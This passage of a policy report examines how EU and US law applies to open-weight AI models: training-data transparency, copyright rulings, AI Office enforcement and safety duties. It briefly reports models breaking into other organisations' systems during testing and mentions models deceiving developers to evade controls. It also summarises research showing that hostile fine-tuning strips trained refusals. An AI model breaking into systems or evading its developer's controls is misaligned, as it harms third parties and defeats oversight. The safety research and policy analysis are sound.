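The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. The best grades still go mostly to European projects built on openly documented data, such as Apertus and the French company Pleias. Among the larger commercial developers, publishing the weights seems to make little difference to the grades. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Thinking Machines' open-weight Inkling has a C+ for both. A C+ is not a high standard, since Willison found little in Inkling's account of its data.

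In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It has since found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Tencent's Hy3 got a C+ and a C, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both and ranks near the bottom. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai appear neither on the list of published summaries nor on the lab's preliminary list of 46 models that should have one but apparently don't. Those 46 models are largely from American and European companies and include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

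A claim has also circulated that only 12 percent of Chinese open models disclose basic information about their training data, but it has no traceable study behind it and is best left out of the argument. The closest available figure is worldwide. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that the share of popular open models disclosing their training data fell from nearly 80 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. The article draws on *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face. The study's coding rules make the decline hard to interpret, because for a derivative model the annotators considered only the data that its maker had added. A modified copy of a fully documented model therefore counts as "not disclosed" if its page mentions no new data. Some of the decline could come from a growing number of derivatives rather than from more secretive developers.

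### Silence on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for responses to the Act among ordinary Hugging Face users. They searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe each model, dataset or demonstration app, for phrases such as "AI Act" and for the regulation's number. Two people read the matches and removed the false ones, leaving 1,394 relevant cards, or 0.033 percent of those searched. Among model cards alone, the share was about 0.05 percent.

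This does not show a non-compliance rate of more than 99.9 percent. About half the cards describe datasets or apps, which don't require a training-data summary. Many of the models are not general-purpose, are small modifications whose makers don't count as providers, or come from people sharing them outside any commercial activity. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider can also comply without naming the Act on the card. It can also publish its summary somewhere other than the card, though doing so may fall short of the Commission's guidance.

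A mention of the Act doesn't prove compliance either. Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned it, 955 made a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some of these statements told users in the EU that they were responsible for following the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that some publishers may be relying on the open-source exemption without qualifying for it.

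### Whether a model contains copies

If the publisher finds evidence that a model was trained on its chapter, it can sue. A claim about the training run depends on where the copying happened. If the developer trained the model in California or Beijing, a European court may have no copy within its territory to rule on. The claim is much stronger if the weights contain a copy of the chapter, because the copy is then present wherever the model is. Two European courts considered this a week apart in November 2025 and reached different results.

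In Munich, the music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT returned much of the lyrics word for word in response to simple prompts. The regional court concluded that the model had memorised them and that this counted as a reproduction under copyright law. Although the model contained the lyrics only as numerical values, a machine could make them readable again. The court also rejected OpenAI's reliance on the text and data mining exception, which covers copies made to analyse a work but not a model's retention of the work itself. On this reasoning, the Lisbon publisher could still have a claim over a memorised chapter even if it had forgotten to opt out.

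In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model file, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that it must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work, and found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

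The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The model in the Munich case demonstrably reproduced lyrics, whereas the London judge found that the image model before her did not store the photographs. An English court might decide differently if a language model recited a whole chapter. Still, the reasoning in each case has very different consequences for people who handle published weights. The table assumes that the model has memorised the chapter and that courts apply the Munich reasoning to downloads, although the Munich case did not involve downloads.

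| Who | If the weights contain a copy (Munich) | If they do not (London) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes the weights | Distributes the chapter along with the model | Is liable only for copying during training, where that took place, or for what its own service outputs |
| Company that hosts the files or sells access | Holds a copy and may be passing it on | Can hold and offer the file, but its service could still output the chapter |
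| Company that downloads the model for its own use | Makes a copy and needs permission or an exception | Needs no permission for the file itself |
| Private individual | May be able to rely on a private-copying exception, unless the source is obviously unlawful | Needs no permission for the file itself |

The Munich reasoning gives rightsholders many more possible defendants, since it applies to every company that downloads the model. It is harsh on those companies, because a business fine-tuning an open-weight model has no practical way to know every text the model has memorised. A customer of a closed model never holds the weights.

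Neither judgment was final. OpenAI could appeal to Munich's higher regional court, and the High Court in London gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what counts as a reproduction under EU law. In 2025, a Hungarian court sent it questions about chatbots and press articles, in a case that the publisher Like Company had brought against Google.

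### What a court can order

A solvent defendant can compensate copyright holders, as the largest copyright settlement over AI training shows. In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic's downloading of pirated copies to keep in a central library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars for each of some 482,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Other companies have paid in advance. OpenAI, for instance, has licensed articles from Axel Springer and the *Financial Times*.

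An open-weight developer with money and customers can pay damages or buy licences in the same way. Whether a court can make it pay depends on where it has assets, not on whether it has released the weights. The settlement also did not require Anthropic to retrain or delete any model. The difference between closed and open-weight models may therefore be small for authors who mainly want compensation for past training.

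The difference is much greater for a publisher that wants the copying to stop. If a court orders a closed provider to stop reproducing the chapter, the provider can filter its outputs the same day and later replace the model with one that has not memorised the text. Under the Munich reasoning, a filter alone would not be enough because the copy would still be in the weights. But the provider can also withdraw those weights. An open-weight developer can do the same only for its own service and for new releases. The publisher would have to find the companies that still use the old version and sue each one.

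Voluntary withdrawal has the same limit. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a model owner's announcement that it had deprecated Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the AI Act. The deprecation did not affect copies that users had saved or uploaded elsewhere.

The Swiss AI Initiative has a partial substitute for a recall, though it covers personal data rather than copyright. It offers users of its Apertus model a file of hashes, short codes computed from text, that reflects the deletion requests it has received. Users can filter the model's outputs against this file, and the developers advise them to download a new version every six months. A similar file could cover copyrighted passages. It would help businesses that want to obey the law, but nobody could make private users install it.

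Because an open-weight developer can do little to correct a model after release, it has more reason than a closed developer to prevent memorisation. Before publishing the weights, it can remove duplicate texts from the training data, since models tend to memorise repeated passages, and test whether the model reproduces protected works.

EU law may change before the courts have finished. According to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), the Commission asked in May whether rightsholders have enough information about training data and whether it should do more to encourage licensing. It may propose legislation in early 2027. Stricter disclosure rules could work equally well for closed and open-weight models, because providers can disclose the information before release. A royalty based on usage would work less well for open-weight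 models, because their developers can't measure use on other people's machines.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

Published weights make it easier for the Lisbon publisher to show that a model has memorised its chapter. With a closed model, the publisher can only type in the beginning of the chapter and see what comes back, and a filter may hide what the model has memorised. With the weights, a researcher can calculate the probability that the model assigns to each next word of the real chapter, as often as they like and without the developer's knowledge. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues used this method in 2025 and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. Under the Munich reasoning, a claimant needs this kind of evidence. But a model may have been trained on the chapter without memorising any of it, and the weights then offer no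 reliable way to find out.

The training data is a much better source for answering the question. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models and offers a tool that matches a model's answers to passages in that data, so the publisher could search for its chapter. Blankvoort distinguishes four kinds of disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. A list of sources is enough to answer many copyright questions, so a developer can help rightsholders without publishing everything.

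Most open-weight models don't come with this much documentation. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares what developers disclose about the first and largest stage of training. It covers 27 releases that offer weights but limited access to other development materials, and only 14 that come with substantial training code and with data, or with enough information for outsiders to reproduce the work. The sample is selective, so the proportions may not hold for the whole market.

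Developers also have a reason to stay in the larger group. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that they became more secretive partly to avoid liability. Any rightsholder whose work is in a published dataset can use it as evidence for a claim, but weights and a vague summary provide very little evidence. In an American lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over internal records, which is how Anthropic's pirated library became part of the case against it. If a developer's staff and servers are beyond the court's reach, the public summary may be the only account of the data that rightsholders ever see.

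## Enforcing the AI Act against providers outside the EU

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It mostly does this by demanding that the provider answer a letter, change a model or pay a fine. But a company that only uploads files for Europeans to download has far fewer reasons to comply than one with European customers.

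### From a letter to a fine

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out those powers in order of escalation:

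- **Requests for information (Article 91).** The Office can demand technical documentation, details of training data and other evidence of compliance.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or the Office's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do it.
- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
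- **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a provider before it has gone through every step on this list. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that it can do so if the provider refuses a request, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can avoid the later stages by offering commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

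### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm is the EU representative of model providers, so it saw the process from their side.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises Euractiv's reporting, describes two sets of requests. One went to selected developers of the most advanced models and covered how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright, including the training-data summary. Some of the security questions make little sense for a model that anyone can download, because nobody needs to steal it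 and its developer can't monitor most of its users.

The Commission has not published the list of recipients. A spokesman said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. "Asia" may well include Chinese developers, but it could also mean Korean or Japanese ones. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said some providers had not received a security request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received one, and none had replied when it published. Whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot had to answer a request is not publicly known.

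The two recipients identified since then, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American companies whose leading models are closed. In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to both companies about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

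Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that the exemption ends when a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The exemption does not apply to a published open-weight model, because uploading it in the course of business already counts as placing it on the market. The Act therefore covers a published open-weight model more clearly than an escaped test model, even if the open-weight model's developer is much harder to reach.

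In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to proceed to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. By early December there was no public report of a fine or formal proceedings against any provider. Four months is a short time for such a case. The first cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, also produced no fines in their first year.

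The Office is also small. In 2026 it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a reply by Virkkunen (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. As enforcement began, the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

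Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post (reported in Yicai by Gao, 2026). If the Office depends on voluntary disclosure even from well-known companies with European staff, it will probably know even less about a developer that discloses nothing.

### A developer with nothing in Europe

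Suppose a company in Asia uploads a large open-weight model to Hugging Face. The company has no office, staff or paying customers in the EU, and it doesn't reply to the AI Office.

The AI Office sends its request for information to an address abroad, since the open-source waiver may mean the company did not have to appoint a representative in the EU. The company must appoint one if its model presents systemic risk, but failing to do so only adds another breach. Either way, the Office has no premises to inspect and no local employee to question, so it can rely only on what the company has chosen to publish.

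Evaluation is the one power that works better on an open-weight model. The Office spent months seeking access to Anthropic's closed Mythos model before the company agreed to share it in June 2026. The Commission has since adopted rules on how providers must grant access. The draft listed source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Office can download an open-weight model and test it without asking, and it could do the same with every modified version it finds online. It would still need expensive hardware and skilled testers, but it could establish that a model is dangerous even if the developer never answers.

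Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission limited power to reduce the danger from an open-weight model. The Commission can request that a provider withdraw or recall a model, including one offered as a free download, but even a cooperative developer could delete only its own uploads. These requests are addressed to providers, so the Commission would need a different legal basis to make Hugging Face or a cloud company remove the copies they hold.

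The remaining option is a fine, which can be as high as 15 million euros even for a company with little revenue, because the higher of the two limits applies. Under the EU treaties, member states' courts enforce the Commission's fines, which works if the company has a bank account or a building in the EU to seize. Courts in other countries generally do not collect a foreign government's penalties. An unpaid fine might still deter the company from opening a European office later, at least until the limitation period runs out, but a company with no such plans can ignore it.

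### What happened with Clearview, DeepSeek and Llama

The EU has already had trouble enforcing its data-protection law, the GDPR, against a company outside its borders. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-search engine from billions of photographs collected from the web without asking the people in them. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have together fined it about 95 million euros. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) notes that Clearview has neither paid nor deleted Europeans' data. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The authority then said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

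The Clearview case shows that a fine can do little against a company with no local assets. But unlike an open-weight developer, which does not control the copies of its released model, Clearview still controls its database and could delete the photographs. If regulators found a way to collect a fine from Clearview, they could probably also force it to comply with their orders.

Italy's action against DeepSeek shows what a government can do when an open-weight developer also runs a service. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, the Italian data-protection authority asked what personal data the company's chatbot collected and where it stored the data. The companies behind DeepSeek answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, a day after the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores,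 the authority ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data.

The weights stayed on Hugging Face, and Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service the same day the app disappeared. An Italian company that lost access to DeepSeek's app could therefore still use the model.

Blocking the DeepSeek app still dealt with much of the Italian authority's concern, because the authority objected to DeepSeek's handling of personal data and a downloaded copy sends no data to DeepSeek. The same approach would fail against a model that was dangerous in itself, such as one that gave effective help with cyberattacks, because downloaded copies would be dangerous too. The AI Act couldn't yet help with R1, because DeepSeek has until August 2027 to make a model of that age comply.

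Meta has staff, offices and hundreds of millions of users in Europe, so it cannot ignore European regulators. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. A month earlier, Ireland's data-protection authority had asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. The licences for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models and for Llama 4 give no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans may use products that others build with the models. Meta chose to withhold the models and no regulator had prohibited them, although Cerqueira Da Costa writes of a ban.

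European law led Meta to exclude Europeans in Llama 4's licence, but not to make the model compliant. Cerqueira Da Costa points out that a European can get round the exclusion by downloading the model through Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. The exclusion therefore mainly restricts companies that obey licences, such as a bank in Frankfurt, and will not stop someone who wants to use the model for fraud.

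### Why a foreign developer might comply

Cerqueira Da Costa overstates the case in concluding that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi "operate entirely beyond the reach of the EU", though that is a fair description of the imaginary company above.

Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is the clearest counterexample. It sells cloud services in Europe and owns AliExpress, an online marketplace that the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. Siemens is building Qwen into its product-design software through a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, as Zhang (2026) reports on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Alibaba's revenue in the year to March 2025 was about 137 billion dollars. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, a 3 percent fine would be about 4 billion dollars, and the EU could collect it from Alibaba's European business.

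DeepSeek and Moonshot have less to lose, but both sell access to their models, and the Commission could threaten that income. Europeans could still use the models through other companies that host the same weights. This makes the threat more credible than a threat to block a closed model, which would hurt every European business that depends on it, but also less useful for stopping people from using the model.

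DeepSeek has negotiated with a European regulator. In 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek's chatbot warned users clearly enough that answers might be false. The authority closed the investigation after DeepSeek committed to better warnings. Although DeepSeek had previously denied operating in Italy, it cared enough about its Italian users to accept an inexpensive remedy.

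Many of the AI Act's requirements below the systemic-risk threshold, such as writing a copyright policy and filling in a summary form, cost little compared with training a model, so even modest European sales might justify complying. Respecting opt-outs may cost more because the developer has to give up data. If the Commission ever told a developer to keep its best model closed, the developer might reasonably decide that releasing it was worth more than its European sales.

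European customers can also put pressure on providers. A company can refuse to build on a model if the developer won't supply the information the company needs for its own compliance, and a public buyer can make such information a condition of a contract. The Commission has opened a channel for companies to report model providers that break the rules, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can expect fewer information requests, according to Christoph, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

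There is little public evidence that Chinese developers have responded to these incentives. No large Chinese model developer was on the first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025. Zhang finds that, a year later, none had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed that code, and Lenovo was the only Chinese-owned company named. Both codes are voluntary, so not signing them does not prove a breach. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether providers have appointed EU representatives. Mätzler, for example, does not name the providers his firm represents.

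Training-data summaries are easier to check, and they do not follow the pattern the market-access argument predicts. DeepSeek has published one, but Alibaba, which has far more European business at stake, does not appear on the AI Accountability Lab's list. Alibaba may have published a summary that the lab missed. If it has not, the AI Office would have an unusually easy case against a Chinese open-weight developer, because the summary's absence would be public knowledge and the company has European assets to lose.

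## Safety duties that assume the provider still controls the model

Providers can't fulfill many safety duties late once people have downloaded a model, because these duties concern what people do with the model after release or require the provider to change it. By contrast, a provider that never published a training-data summary can still write one after millions of downloads.

In the EU, these duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies only to systemic-risk models. The Code of Practice turns Article 55 into detailed commitments for providers that sign the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces these commitments with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

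California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, is the first state statute specifically on the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

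Neither state exempts open-weight models, but both laws start at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold. If about 154 billion of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters are active, as estimated earlier, it would reach 10^26 only after some 108 trillion training tokens, three times the 36 trillion in the Commission's example. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count toward the total, so the model may be closer to the threshold than this suggests. Still, many leading open-weight models probably fall below the American threshold.

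### Eight duties compared

| Duty | Where it comes from | What a closed provider does | What an open-weight provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Article 55; SB 53 requires a public summary of risk assessments | Tests the model as customers will use it | Everything, but it also has to test what others could turn the model into |
| Reduce risks | Article 55 | Trains refusals, filters traffic, limits access | Choose the training data, train the model, delay or stage the release |
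| Monitor use | EU Code | Searches its own traffic for abuse | Monitor its own service, watch public sources and collect reports |
| Report incidents | Article 55, SB 53, RAISE | Reconstructs the incident from its logs | Report what it hears about, often without the user's prompts |
| Secure the weights | Article 55, SB 53 | Guards them for as long as it keeps the model | Guard them until publication |
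| Correct faults | Article 55 | Replaces the model for everyone | Publish a better version and warn users |
| Withdraw the model | EU Code; Commission powers under Article 93 | Shuts it down | Close its own service and delete its own uploads |
| Mark generated content | Article 50 | Marks each output on its servers | Supply marking software or train a mark into the weights; users can remove both |

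Every provider can test a model before release. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires evaluations with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Signatories of the code also send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. An open-weight provider can't count filters and account checks as part of the system under test, as a closed provider can, because users can discard them. The code therefore requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the provider plans to distribute the model.

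The drafters wrote the monitoring duty so that providers of open-weight models can meet it. A signatory must monitor the model inside its own products. Elsewhere it can choose among methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. It must also give independent evaluators free access, which it can do by publishing the weights. These monitoring methods can reveal a popular modified version or a new kind of malware, but they will rarely reveal a fraudster running the model at home.

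Incident reporting is also weaker when providers cannot see how downloaded copies are used. The code gives providers 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy and nobody identifies the model, the period never starts. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and RAISE allows 72 hours.

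Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury. This hardly applies to open weights, which anyone may download and modify. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which assumes that the developer has controls over the model. The other two, harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury, can still involve a downloaded copy.

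The EU and California both sensibly limit the duty to secure weights. The EU Code ends the duty once the provider publishes or securely deletes the weights, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But the Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights, on the reasoning that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. A single strong open release can therefore relax the security commitment for every weaker closed model.

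Signatories have to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their safety case, such as users being able to connect the model to powerful new tools. If one of these conditions arises, a closed provider can restrict the model, while an open-weight provider can update its report but can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

Article 50's marking duty falls on the provider of an AI system, so a company that builds an image generator on someone else's open-weight model must ensure that the images carry a machine-readable mark. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to White & Case. The mark has to be effective only "as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in AI News' *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*. This qualification matters for open-weight models because users can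 switch off marks that separate software adds, and marks trained into the weights can become undetectable after ordinary compression, fine-tuning or merging, as Casper and colleagues report.

### California's attempt at a shutdown duty

California's legislature had already faced the problem of withdrawing released models in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Early drafts defined the term broadly enough to worry open-weight developers, who could not switch off other people's copies. Legislators then narrowed the definition to training runs and to copies and derivative models that the developer controlled.

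The amendment made the duty possible to obey but nearly useless against a dangerous open-weight model, because the developer could comply by switching off its own servers while every other copy kept running.

SB 1047's duties before release would have affected open-weight developers more than its duties after release. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor certain modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics objected that no developer could foresee what strangers would do with a model. Supporters could reply that developers who cannot intervene later have more reason to consider modifications before release. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

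### Why trained refusals do not last

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, using far less data. This later training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights, and more training can reverse the change.

Researchers often measure how well a safeguard resists hostile fine-tuning in training steps. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights, usually based on a batch of examples. Hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone, within dozens of steps, the leading methods for safety training and for "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget a subject. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when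 other researchers attack these safeguards, the best last only several hundred steps.

For example, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model against simulated attacks so that later fine-tuning would fail to restore the dangerous ability. Qi and colleagues retested the method that year in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat it. The original tests had covered too few kinds of attack. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

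Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capabilities more in larger models. As models grow, a refusal rate measured before release therefore becomes a less reliable guide to what an attacker could get from the weights.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on data with text relevant to biological threats filtered out. The filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier, a smaller model, to select which of them to remove. Filtering added less than 1 percent to training compute.

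The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology and did about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on biothreat-related text. The filtering still held up after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

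This is the best published evidence for a safeguard that stays in the model file, but it has limits. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05 percent of the amount originally used to train the models. Casper and O'Brien, who worked on both papers, concede in the later one that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how much bigger. The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when the researchers supplied the relevant text with the question, so connecting a model to a search engine may make up for what its developer removed.

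Other results have been mixed. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2025 that filtering training data cut a model's margin over random guessing by about a third on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI tried a filter on its open-weight gpt-oss models and found it ineffective. Outsiders cannot explain the difference because developers publish too little about how much text they remove.

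Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. It works less well against narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. This is a serious gap because hacking is one of the abilities in which open-weight models have recently improved most. A newer approach trains selected abilities into separate parts of the model, which the developer can withhold at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

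### Testing a deliberately worsened model

If others can remove a model's safeguards, its developer can remove them first to find out what the model could then do. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained private versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the tests. The biology version could browse the web, and the hacking version practised on security challenges that required it to run code.

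Both versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The biology version was slightly more capable than other open-weight models in some respects, but it was not a substantial advance. OpenAI treated these results as support for publishing the weights.

The design is much more informative than a refusal test because it measures what a capable attacker could extract. But OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and the result depended on how well its team could improve the model in 2025. An attacker in 2027 will have better training methods and tools for the same weights. The comparison with other models also reflected only those available at the time, so it can't justify releasing a much stronger model today.

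Few developers have publicly followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned filtering training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a section. Only gpt-oss's documentation reported tampering tests, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have used methods without reporting them, but buyers and regulators can't rely on unreported tests.

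Model cards, the pages that accompany models on Hugging Face, don't fill the gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. About three-quarters had some safety-specific content, but much of it consisted of warnings that the model might produce harmful text, without explaining how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed. More popular models did not have better documentation.

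### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still correct them. It might start with a few vetted testers, then offer an API, and publish the weights last, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The EU Code lists initially withholding the weights as an example of a safety measure, so a signatory can count the delay toward its duty to reduce risk.

An ordinary API doesn't show what people will do once they can retrain the model. A developer can learn more by offering hosted fine-tuning during the trial and watching what customers attempt. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would then have reason to leave the service fairly unrestricted, since blocking harmful training data would hide the behaviour it wants to study. That makes the trial somewhat risky, though the developer can still close an account or end the trial.

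Some partial releases also let the developer keep some control permanently. In a split deployment, the user downloads part of the model, and every answer has to pass through the rest on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encryption could in theory let people hold a model but not run it without the developer's help, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. With either approach, users also lose offline use and independence from the developer, which are among the main reasons people want open weights.

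### Stricter duties before release

Because many duties lapse or weaken once a model is released, several proposals focus on the period before release. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should open a model in tiers, opening each tier only if there is evidence that the risks are manageable. They found no common standard for deciding whether to open a model, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

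Two linked Chinese frameworks from 2026 try to supply a standard. In the summer, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published version 2.0 of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It defines "red lines", outcomes that a developer must not allow, and "yellow lines", early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. For models between the two lines, it relies heavily on identity checks, API filters and oversight of deployment. The November framework, written by Tse and colleagues for Concordia and Z.ai, is for developers who lose those controls by publishing weights.

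The November framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model in full, provided its risk would be acceptable even without safeguards. The framework calls for staged or restricted access to yellow-zone models, and red-zone models stay unpublished until the developer has reassessed them. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework can only leave the response to hosts, distributors and defenders.

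Tse and colleagues also want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They base the threshold on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced team could extract from it, and how well society could cope.

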